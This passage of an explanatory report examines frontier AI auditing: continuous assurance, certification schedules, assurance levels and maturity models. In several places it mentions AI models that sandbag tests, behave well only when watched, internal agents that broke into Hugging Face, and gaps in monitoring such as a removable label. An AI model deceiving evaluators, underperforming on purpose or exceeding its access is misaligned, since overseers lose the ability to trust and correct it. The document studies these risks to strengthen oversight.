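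After that, the software runs in a loop. It gathers evidence such as logs and model parameters, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and reports whether the system conforms. Later rounds show whether any corrective action worked. A round can start on a fixed date, when the developer updates the system, or after a warning sign such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

In one of ETSI's two invented examples, a company's AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies, and might leak names, email addresses or phone numbers. The company allows such data in no more than 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries. Software scans them every week and whenever a new version goes live, and the company keeps the evidence for 180 days. In July 2025 the scan finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of entries, so the system passes.

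The other example is a model that forecasts demand for a retailer's products. Its predictions will get worse if shoppers' behaviour drifts from its training data. An index measures this drift daily against a limit of 0.20, and in the first week of August it reaches 0.27. The software marks the system "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain the model on recent data by 15 August, eight days later. According to the report, the index had been above the limit for three consecutive days. The written metric includes no three-day delay, so a real assurer would want to know whether the earlier breaches also changed the system's status.

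A company can use this system to assess itself, or give the results to an outside assessor. It can also give a certification body a continuous feed of evidence for what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which the certification body's software may renew or revoke automatically. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. A company that builds on someone else's model can also query the supplier's current status as part of its own assessment, so a frontier developer's lapse could automatically affect its customers' certificates.

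Continuous assurance still depends on a review at a single point in time. Interested parties approve the chosen metrics and methods once, and again only after a significant change. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that the traditional audit therefore remains, but its focus shifts. The auditor spends less time examining the AI system and more time examining how it is monitored. Brown runs an audit firm and has an interest in this conclusion, but the text of the specification supports it.

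Brown also expects this initial review to be small, well-defined work that an outsider can finish in weeks. That may be true for the support assistant, but it seems optimistic for a frontier developer, because researchers do not yet know how to measure some of the most serious risks, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. ETSI's method also covers only one system at a time, so the developer would still need a broader review of the company.

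### Certificates that follow a calendar

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, assesses the organisation. The standard covers an AI "management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, contains the rules for certifiers.

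A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier first conducts a two-stage audit, then smaller "surveillance" audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, so a nine-day initial audit would be followed by audits of about three days in each of the next two years.

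Between visits, the organisation must tell the certifier without delay about anything that might affect its ability to meet the standard. The listed examples include changes of ownership or key staff and major changes to the management system. They do not include a new and much more capable model, although a developer would have to report a release that disrupted its procedures enough to affect its ability to meet the standard. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. It must also refuse to start the initial audit if the organisation withholds confidential material that the certifier needs to audit the system adequately.

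This schedule is reasonable for governance but would be a poor one for model behaviour. A valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that anyone has recently tested the developer's newest model.

A newer scheme pairs a conventional audit, the SOC 2 examination, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves more frequent technical tests. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) joined in October 2026 to offer the scheme, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Schellman, a firm that audits companies against AIUC-1, says the testing includes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with the agent's behaviour tested every quarter.

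In the illustration above, quarterly tests would keep a conclusion current about half the time, three times as long as an annual audit would. Customers would still benefit from asking for the latest test results as well as the certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that AIUC-1 itself changes every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. These changes help keep the tests from becoming outdated, but they make trends harder to read, since an agent that passes in both March and September may have passed different tests. AICPA, the accounting body, is also consulting on new SOC 2 criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

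Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step. Avani Desai heads Schellman and so has a commercial interest, but also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. The warning applies to this scheme too, because a test of how a customer-service agent behaves would provide almost no evidence of how a frontier developer trains its next model or guards the weights.

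### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors could reduce the reliance on the developer to report changes, which is the weakest point in the calculation. An evaluator with employee-like access, such as a member of METR's team at Anthropic, may learn of a change from an engineer or an internal plan before anyone files a notice. The evaluator can also ask questions the same day instead of waiting for a scheduled visit.

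But the METR team has six members, and Anthropic already had about 1,300 employees in 2025. The evaluators cannot follow everything, so they will still need software that flags changes and a requirement that Anthropic's staff report the important ones. They also need rules for deciding whether earlier conclusions still hold. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic describes the situation in October 2026. Someone reading it the following spring would need to know whether METR still stood by it, however much access the team had had since.

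Until embedded evaluators have common reporting standards, a contract could require them to publish each conclusion with the conditions under which it holds, and to announce when any of those conditions is no longer met. The announcement wouldn't have to reveal the confidential change behind it. A statement such as "The March conclusion on agent monitoring no longer applies" would be enough to warn a customer.

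### Where the machinery breaks

Automated monitoring usually relies on evidence that the developer supplies. A company could leave an internal model out of the feed or forget to connect a new tool to it. The removable label that METR found in Anthropic's agent monitoring was a gap of this kind. For audits that aim for the highest confidence, Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and giving employees a protected way to report omissions. They also suggest tracking the company's use of computing power, which could expose a large undeclared training run. They would have the auditor assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

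Developers also tend to set the thresholds. Under ETSI's rules, the company being assessed defines the metrics and thresholds, and an outside assessor verifies or formally accepts them. In the support-ticket example, the engineering team accepted a leak rate below 0.5 per cent, which would allow up to 5,000 outputs containing personal data in every million. That threshold may be defensible, since detection tools raise false alarms, but customers whose phone numbers leak might have chosen a different one. A company can also accept a risk outright, which removes it from the assessment. An assurer should therefore publish the list of accepted risks alongside the results, or at least say how many there are.

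Even a well-chosen threshold works only if the measurement is accurate. The 0.3 per cent in ETSI's example is the share of entries in which the scanner *detected* personal data. If the scanner missed half the leaks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6 per cent and the system should have failed. ETSI requires companies to document the uncertainty of their measurements, including that of any AI inside the measuring tool. Brown adds that a company cannot establish that one AI system is reliable by checking it with a second, untested one. Somebody independent has to test the checker, for instance by planting known leaks and counting how many it finds.

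People may also stop reading the alerts. If a monitor runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, it will raise about 730 false alarms a year, against the six real changes in the illustration. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms are likely to dismiss a real one too. ETSI asks for a named owner for each system, with the authority to spend money on a problem, which should help a little. The assurer could test the monitoring more directly by agreeing a harmless change with a senior manager, without telling the monitoring team, and timing the response.

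Finally, some matters cannot be measured. Software can record that a safety committee met before a release, but it cannot easily tell whether the members felt free to object, or whether an executive had already promised the launch date to a customer. ETSI admits a requirement to its scheme only if someone can derive metrics from it and audit them continuously, so such questions tend to be excluded from the start. A status page could then show every check passing because nobody could devise a check for the worst problem. Interviews and long reviews have to cover these matters, and the page should show the date a person last examined them.

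## How much confidence an audit gives: the four AI Assurance Levels

A conclusion can be up to date and still rest on weak evidence. If an auditor asks a company every month whether its safety policy has changed, the answer is recent, but it is still only the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much a reader has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-4, the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

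Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive them could well succeed. Auditors try to rule out deliberate deception only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a standard accounting term. AAL-4 is called "very high assurance", which has no settled meaning among auditors. Brundage and colleagues took that idea from the verification of arms control treaties.

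Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Time | Access to the AI systems | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, several versions | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
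| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

### AAL-1: a few weeks, largely on the company's word

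At AAL-1, one organisation or small team examines one AI system by sending it prompts. The team can read the model's written reasoning and turn the safety filters on and off. It runs its own private tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks or biology, and does some red-teaming, which means trying to make the system misbehave.

The team learns about the company mainly from documents, such as an organisation chart and written statements about how the company trained the model. It also interviews a few key people about who reports to whom.

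This is enough to find a model that writes working attack code under standard tests, a filter that fails in basic ways, or paperwork that plainly contradicts the company's published policy. The team will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the written procedure, and any system it wasn't told about. The example conclusion, from a three-week evaluation, is only that the team found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks.

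### AAL-2: months, and evidence the auditors gather themselves

At AAL-2, auditors still use the company's documents but base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They see some of the model's internals, samples of the training logs, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. They can test the model with every safeguard removed. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe.

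The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, which could expose a company that had reported only its best results. They look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They compare release checklists and incident records with accounts from staff in several departments. In the example conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's tests of what the model can do and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment.

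AAL-2 is the first level with an element of continuous assurance, because auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They build a statistical signature of the model's behaviour and compare it with the public product. This technique, called fingerprinting, is less mature than the rest of AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues list it among the methods that need more research, and say few studies have tested whether it can detect changes to anything besides the weights. If an engineer relaxed a filter for one customer, the signature might not reveal it.

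Accredited organisations do this work, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for any specialist subcontractors. These organisations must meet stricter independence rules than at AAL-1, such as waiting periods for people moving between auditor and developer. They assume their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

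### AAL-3: years, with everything open to inspection

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have full access to the models and training data, can interview all relevant staff, and can read internal messages about safety and security. They review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, while software monitors the models' behaviour for changes.

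The auditors also track the company's computing power to expose undeclared training runs, which is called "compute accounting". The example conclusion is that the auditors can continuously see every major training run and deployment, and that the accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed size.

Several accredited auditors share the work. An oversight body reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit.

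AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. They could still miss deception that relies on compromised monitoring software, collusion between several parties, or chips that a supplier has tampered with. Brundage and colleagues concede that a reader who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

### AAL-4: confidence against a determined cheat

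AAL-4 is for that reader, such as the American and Chinese governments, which might want to verify that companies in both countries were keeping to a safety agreement. Several unconnected audit teams would work independently, inspect sites without warning and interview staff. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who disclosed unaccounted-for computing power. Other specialists would attack the verification tools.

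In the example conclusion, hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company complied with agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Governments would probably have to take part. The auditors could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model until its own tests show that the safeguards block help with biological weapons.

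At AAL-1, the auditor gets the newest model for four weeks, asks it 2,000 questions with the filter on, and receives no dangerous answers. By a common statistical rule (3 divided by 2,000), the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model would give dangerous answers to fewer than about 0.15 per cent of similar questions. That is fairly strong evidence about this version of the model. But the company's claim was about what it does before every release, and the auditor's only evidence for that is a policy document and a signed statement.

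At AAL-2, the auditors rerun some of the company's tests and get matching results. The approval log shows that testing finished on 3 March and that the release committee met on 5 March, and two engineers interviewed separately give the same account. The auditors can now say that, for this release, the company kept its promise to finish testing before the committee met. If the committee had met first, the log would have revealed a breach that the auditors could not have found with any number of test questions. But the company may also have sent a customised model to a large client in April, and the auditors would not know about it if it was missing from the list they sampled from.

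At AAL-3, the auditors should find the April model because they follow all deployments as they happen. Compute accounting might not help, since a small amount of extra training could fall below the agreed size. After two years, the auditors can say that the company tested before every release they saw, and that they would very likely have noticed any other releases.

Brundage and colleagues define an assurance level as how confident the auditor is, but in their descriptions the higher levels also cover more, going from one version of a model to one release and then to every release. An auditor at AAL-1 can therefore be very confident in a narrow claim. A customer who sees only the words "limited assurance" cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the claim was narrow.

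### Which level to ask for

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As an example, they suggest that the leading developers could be those that, at some point in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't otherwise specify which level suits which company.

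Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates may be too low. The computing credits alone for METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI fall within the estimated cost range for a whole AAL-1 engagement. Automation should make some of the work cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues note that auditors may want to use more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

AAL-1 seems a low minimum for companies whose most serious risks arise internally. An AAL-1 audit of a public chatbot would provide almost no evidence about the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. AAL-2 suits these risks better, if the auditors include internal systems in their sample.

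### Why the top levels were out of reach, and what has happened since

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An auditor at these levels has to be confident that nothing important is missing from the evidence, which is hard when someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor also has to notice changes that take effect almost instantly, such as switching off a safety feature. The evidence that would convince a sceptic is often the company's most valuable secret information.

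Some of the proposed remedies are simple, such as vetting auditors, dividing secrets among them, or having them work inside the company. Others need new technology, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Researchers still have to make these proofs efficient enough to use at scale.

The clearest technical progress since then has been on secrecy. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the new institute planned pilots to take auditing "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with AVERI and other partners, calling it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

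An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally has to reveal the test questions to the developer, which could then train on them. In the pilot, the encrypted questions and model weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even its operator cannot read. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

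MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several gaps in the pilot. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on a single chip. Google kept some of its code hidden, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed the report certifying that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI had to trust Google about that. Encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing work, while legal agreements and code review were the bigger expense. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

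This went well beyond a 2024 demonstration in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, and five rows of test data. But it tested only one tool that auditors at the higher levels might use, and it covered much less than an AAL-3 audit would. For AAL-4, someone other than the audited company would have to vouch for the enclave.

The scale seems to have changed little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, describes the same four levels and says the scope at AAL-2 and above is the most expansive its authors know of in the literature. Brundage and colleagues called the levels "preliminary sketches" and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously.

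### Should duration and depth share one scale?

The four levels rest on the idea that time, access and suspicion increase together. In the best-documented work of 2026 they often did not.

A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but had direct access to live internal systems. The investigation at OpenAI was shorter. The investigators could read the agents' internal transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which even an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do. They also had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). MINT Research notes that the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

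The standing METR team at Anthropic is closer to AAL-3 in its intended duration, but it is a single team of six people. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect their work. Charnock and colleagues treat duration, timing, access and contractual terms as separate choices, which makes all three arrangements easier to describe.

A long engagement with shallow access would not qualify as AAL-3, which requires full access to the models regardless of the contract's length. But a developer could still confuse people by truthfully announcing "multi-year independent oversight with continuous monitoring" when the auditor only sends prompts to the public product.

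More time strengthens some kinds of evidence but not others. If the auditor in the example above asked 2,000 questions a month for a year and the model never changed or gave a dangerous answer, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall from 0.15 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that some customers receive a version with weaker safeguards, the auditor cannot be more than 90 per cent sure that every customer is protected, whether after one month or twelve. To be more confident, the auditor needs to see the deployment records.

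Deeper access does not always help either. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors, separately varying how deeply each could access a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. More queries and capacity mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. Some access to the internals was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, but deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. In some cases, auditors could make up for shallower access with more queries or capacity.

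Two of the three experiments used small models built for the purpose, and none of the three varied the length of the audit or access to staff. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about auditing a frontier developer. They do suggest that how much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

Apollo Research has proposed a scale for examining training runs, based only on the kind of evidence available. As MINT Research describes it, the first tier gives outsiders saved copies of the model, the second adds the training data and records of the model's behaviour in training, and the third covers how the developer responded to warning signs. An evaluator with saved copies can discover that a model fakes good behaviour in the evaluator's own tests. But even another year of testing those copies would not show whether the model also did so in training, where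 the developer may have rewarded it repeatedly, so the evaluator needs the training records as well.

Suspicion is also hard to fit on the same scale as access. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be more independent as their access deepens, but Goyal and colleagues describe a possible future in which a few embedded evaluators have deep access and a larger number of more independent outside auditors see less.

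There is still a good case for a single grade, because customers and lawmakers need something short to put in a contract or a statute, and the components of the grade do make each other more useful. Full access for two days would be mostly wasted, because nobody could study that much material so quickly. Years of automated alerts would be of little use to an auditor with no right to ask what caused them.

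A single grade needs a rule for audits that are stronger on some elements than others, and Brundage and colleagues do not provide one. The most cautious rule would be to grade an audit by its weakest element. Kim and colleagues similarly give an AI system the rating of its worst-rated stage of development. Their lowest rating means the assurer had inadequate access. The next rating up means access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. Because this scale mixes assurance with maturity, a company with poor practices could move up from the lowest rating by giving the assurer adequate access.

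Under a weakest-element rule, the OpenAI investigation would not reach AAL-1, although it produced some of the most useful public evidence of the year. An auditor could avoid this problem by listing the main facts beside the grade, for example: "Below AAL-1. Six days on site; internal transcripts but no access to the main model; seven agreed questions; company could redact non-public information."

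## How maturity levels are defined

An assurer needs a maturity level to grade the developer's practice rather than the audit. The best-known scale of this kind, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), started as a purchasing tool. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in 1986, with help from the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, because the US government wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes five levels.

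| Level | How the organisation works | Areas of practice at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on individuals | None |
| 2, Repeatable | Managers plan and track projects, so they can repeat earlier successes on similar work | 6, such as project planning |
| 3, Defined | All projects adapt one documented, company-wide process | 7, such as training and peer review |
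| 4, Managed | Managers set numerical quality goals and measure against them | 2, such as quality management |
| 5, Optimizing | Staff use measurements and pilot projects to keep improving the process | 3, such as defect prevention |

An organisation satisfies an area of practice only if it meets all of that area's goals. A company with excellent peer reviews but no reliable project plans is still at Level 1.

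Paulk and colleagues advise against skipping levels. A company can benefit from adopting a practice from a higher level, but without the basics the practice tends to fail under stress, when the company needs it most. At a frontier developer, for example, an excellent red team would be of limited use if managers could cut its tests short whenever a launch was close.

Organisations at Level 1 often make products that work, thanks to the "heroics" of particular people, but may struggle to repeat that success once those people leave. A frontier developer with many excellent safety researchers could easily be at Level 1.

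The scale is ordinal, so it ranks organisations without measuring the distance between them. Paulk and colleagues expected moving from Level 1 to Level 2 to take several years, and each later move to take about two years. So few organisations had reached Levels 4 and 5 by 1993 that Paulk and colleagues relied heavily on analogies with other industries to describe those levels.

### One level for the company, or one for each area

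The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), also has five levels. "Managed" was Level 4 in the CMM, but Tutorialspoint's *CMMI Maturity Levels* lists it as Level 2 in CMMI and gives Level 4 as "Quantitatively Managed". If a supplier calls its process "managed" without naming the model, a customer can't tell which level it means.

A more important change let organisations choose between two kinds of rating. In the "staged" version, an organisation receives a single maturity level for a fixed set of areas, which makes it easy to compare with others (Carnegie Mellon University, 2004). In the "continuous" version, it receives a separate capability level for each area. Microsoft's *Background to CMMI* counts 22 areas and describes the result as a profile rather than a single number. It adds that most executives understand a single number best, so there are ways to convert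 a profile into one.

Suppose an assurer grades a frontier developer at 4 for protecting its model weights, 4 for responding to incidents and 1 for monitoring its internal AI agents. If all three areas are compulsory, the company's staged rating is 1. Its average is 3, although none of the areas is at that level. The full profile of 4, 4 and 1 takes only a little longer to read, and it shows that monitoring is the dangerous weakness and the place to spend money next. The profile therefore seems clearly better for continuing assurance. A customer comparing forty suppliers may still want one number, and the rule for producing it then matters a great deal, because it determines whether this company gets a 1 or a 3.

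### What a level is made of

The definition of a maturity level must specify four things if two assurers are to apply it in the same way. These are the area of practice, what an assurer would observe there, the evidence the assurer must collect, and a rule for deciding whether the organisation has reached the level.

As an illustration, take the way a developer responds when one of its internal AI agents breaks the rules. An assurer might use these descriptions:

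| Level | What the assurer observes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff handle each incident as they see fit |
| 2 | A written procedure says who investigates and by when, but staff often depart from it |
| 3 | Staff followed the procedure, including the deadlines, in at least 19 of 20 incidents |
| 4 | The company has also changed its controls after incidents and tested the changes |

The evidence would be the incident log, the messages and records behind each incident, and interviews with the people involved. The assurer, not the company, would pick the 20 incidents. To reach a level, the company would have to meet the descriptions of that level and every level below it.

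An assurer cannot observe whether "the company handles incidents well", so that would be useless as a description of a maturity level. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their maturity model in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. They use statements such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues caused by our AI systems" and avoid ones such as "Our AI systems are fair".

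Dotan and colleagues also want assessors to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that a company does not do something. If the developer in the illustration refused to show its incident log, the assurer would not know whether the developer belonged at Level 1 or Level 4. "Not rated" would be the accurate result, since the refusal limits the assurance but shows little about the practice.

The sample size also affects assurance. Even if staff followed the procedure in all 20 incidents, the assurer could be 95 per cent confident only that they depart from it in fewer than about 14 per cent of incidents.

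People can also mistake an assessment questionnaire for the maturity model itself. Paulk and colleagues complain that this happened too often with the questionnaire the Software Engineering Institute released in 1987 to help companies find weak spots.

### Systematic practice and good results

The CMM's levels mostly describe how systematic a practice is. Paulk and colleagues define maturity as the extent to which an organisation explicitly defines, manages, measures and controls a process, and makes it effective. They treat actual results separately, as something maturity should help to predict. If ten similar projects were all due on 1 May, for example, their average delivery date should move closer to 1 May as the organisation matured.

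They also caution that when a project uses radically new technology, staff are still learning, and the results may fall short of what the organisation can normally achieve. Frontier AI developers are in this position with almost every new model.

Dotan and colleagues grade companies on what they do rather than on how fair or safe their systems turn out to be. They reason that concepts such as fairness depend on context, and that organisations should be free to interpret them. They accept that a company could score well while still doing harm, but note that companies can game direct measures of harm.

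The worst outcomes also happen too rarely to grade developers by them. Suppose one developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and a better-protected rival has a 2 per cent chance. The first would still have a 73 per cent chance of getting through three years without a theft, against 94 per cent for its rival. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of good security. An assurer would learn more by hiring people to try to steal a decoy file.

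Staged tests are a reasonable compromise because they produce results without waiting for a disaster. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, takes a similar approach. It grades a single release of an agent on eight levels, from 0 to 7 ("Independently tested"). Documents and code are enough for levels 1 and 2. From level 3 upwards, the agent has to show all of a set of safety behaviours in actual runs, and the evidence has to become stronger and more independent as the levels rise.

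Those upper levels measure both how well the agent behaves and how sure anyone can be of it. An agent that behaved impeccably would stay below level 7 until an independent party had tested it. That gives its developer a good reason to seek independent testing, but a reader who sees "level 6" cannot tell whether the agent has a weakness or just hasn't been tested by an outsider.

### The Carnegie Mellon matrix

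Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, who distinguish assurance from audit, grade practice and results separately. Their maturity matrix groups the stages of an AI system's life cycle into five categories, each with subcategories.

| Stages | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition and problem formulation | 9 | Purpose; alternatives to AI |
| Data collection and processing | 9 | Data needs; legal and ethical compliance |
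| Statistical modelling | 7 | Models considered; fit with real-world conditions |
| Testing and validation | 6 | Experimental design; impact assessment |
| Deployment and monitoring | 10 | Guidance for users; response to harm |

Each of the 41 subcategories has a row for the process the team followed and another for the outcome, so a full assessment produces 82 grades. The assurer grades the process from interviews and the outcome from data, code, models and documents. Every row has the same four levels: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

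"Organizational feasibility", for example, concerns whether the system suits the way the organisation works. In shortened form, the descriptions are:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task now or how the system would fit in | The existing way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| Basic | The team has looked at how people do the task now, but may not have won agreement on how the system will fit in | The system matches some existing best practices, but disrupts work and fits the business poorly |
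| Intermediate | The team has won agreement, but could have consulted more people or documents | The system matches most best practices and, despite major changes to people's work, fits the business overall |
| Industry-Leading | The team has considered the matter fully and won agreement | The system matches existing best practices and fits the business |

Separate rows for process and outcome are useful here because a team might consult everyone and still build something that disrupts their work, or consult nobody and build something good by chance. Kim and colleagues regard each as an incomplete signal of quality, and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes a better outcome.

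Some of the descriptions would be hard to apply consistently. In the process row above, Intermediate and Industry-Leading teams have both won agreement, so the assurer has to tell them apart by judging whether a team should have asked a few more people. Elsewhere, an Industry-Leading team must have considered "a sufficient number" of potential risks, but the assurer has to decide how many is sufficient.

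The outcome rows on stakeholder engagement also seem to contain a drafting error. For four of the five groups of stages, the Industry-Leading description is that all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated". Read literally, this would give the top grade to a team that ignored all of the input. For deployment and monitoring, the description is that the input has been incorporated, which is surely what Kim and colleagues meant throughout. An experienced assurer would notice the error at once, but software that applied the matrix automatically might not detect it.

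### From 82 grades to one

Kim and colleagues rate each group of stages by its worst row and the whole system by its worst group, so the worst of the 82 grades determines the system's rating.

| Worst result in any row | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| The assurer lacked the access to grade it | 1: Inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: Falls short of baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: Meets baseline expectations, without evidence of best practice |
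| Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: Meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

The difference between Intermediate and Industry-Leading has no effect on the overall grade. A system with 82 Intermediate grades receives a 4, as does one with 82 Industry-Leading grades.

A 3 can also sound better than it should, because the Basic level allows failings that many readers would expect a baseline to exclude. In the row on regulatory compliance, the Basic outcome is that compliance is "partial at best", so a system that breaks some of the relevant rules could receive an overall grade for meeting baseline expectations. In the row on responding to harm, a company can reach Basic with a procedure for withdrawing a faulty model, even if it has never tested that procedure.

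The first grade concerns access rather than quality. A system receives a 1 for inadequate access if the company withholds an embarrassing document, whereas handing it over would earn the system a 2 for poor practice. Some companies might still prefer the lower grade because they could blame it on confidentiality. Placing "not rated" outside the scale would distinguish inadequate access from poor practice more clearly.

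A worst-row rule magnifies the assurer's mistakes. If an assurer wrongly marked 1 row in 100 as Lagging, and the mistakes were independent, a sound system would have a 56 per cent chance of wrongly being graded 2. The rule also gives every row the same weight. Failing to document the choice of a statistical model lowers the overall grade as much as having no plan for when the system harms someone.

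Under the more selective rule in *AgentStripes*, a release must pass on every safety behaviour, because a weakness there can cause harm that strengths elsewhere do not offset. A separate score covers the breadth of its other capabilities. A frontier developer's assurer could likewise require a pass on weight security or the monitoring of internal agents, and average the scores for paperwork.

Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by including in the final report the rating for each group of stages and the grade for every row, so readers who read that far have the full profile.

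### Where the Carnegie Mellon levels come from

Kim and colleagues drew the descriptions from earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems for real organisations. The Basic column represents what they consider baseline expectations, and the two higher columns best practice. They then tried the matrix on two systems but collected no data on outcomes, so half of it remains largely untried.

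The matrix suits an organisation that wants a particular system for a particular job, such as allocating housing assistance. It begins by establishing whether the organisation needs AI at all. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought the framework less applicable to general-purpose systems, and the rows support this, since none covers the theft of model weights, tests of dangerous capabilities, or AI agents that a developer uses internally.

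### How other AI maturity models compare

Dotan and colleagues built their model on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model contains 60 statements grouped into nine topics. An assessor inside or outside the company can score all 60 statements or, to save time, only the nine topics.

The assessor first judges three matters as low, medium or high. Coverage is how much of the topic the company deals with. Robustness is whether it does the work regularly and systematically, with trained people and enough money, and adapts when things change. Input diversity is how wide a range of people it consults. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, and the total gives the score:

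| Points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A company might test the security of all its systems thoroughly and regularly but never ask anyone outside the engineering team what could go wrong. Its two high ratings and one low rating total seven points, which gives it a score of 3. A company with medium ratings on all three criteria has six points and also scores 3. Only the written reasons that Dotan and colleagues require along with the score distinguish the two companies.

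The assessor can then average the scores by type of activity or by subject, such as privacy or security. These averages can reveal problems. For example, a company with high scores for governance and low ones for everything else may have written policies that nobody follows. But averages can also hide a serious failure, since nine scores of 5 and one of 1 average 4.6. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a single grade at the bottom of the scale would limit the whole system to a 2.

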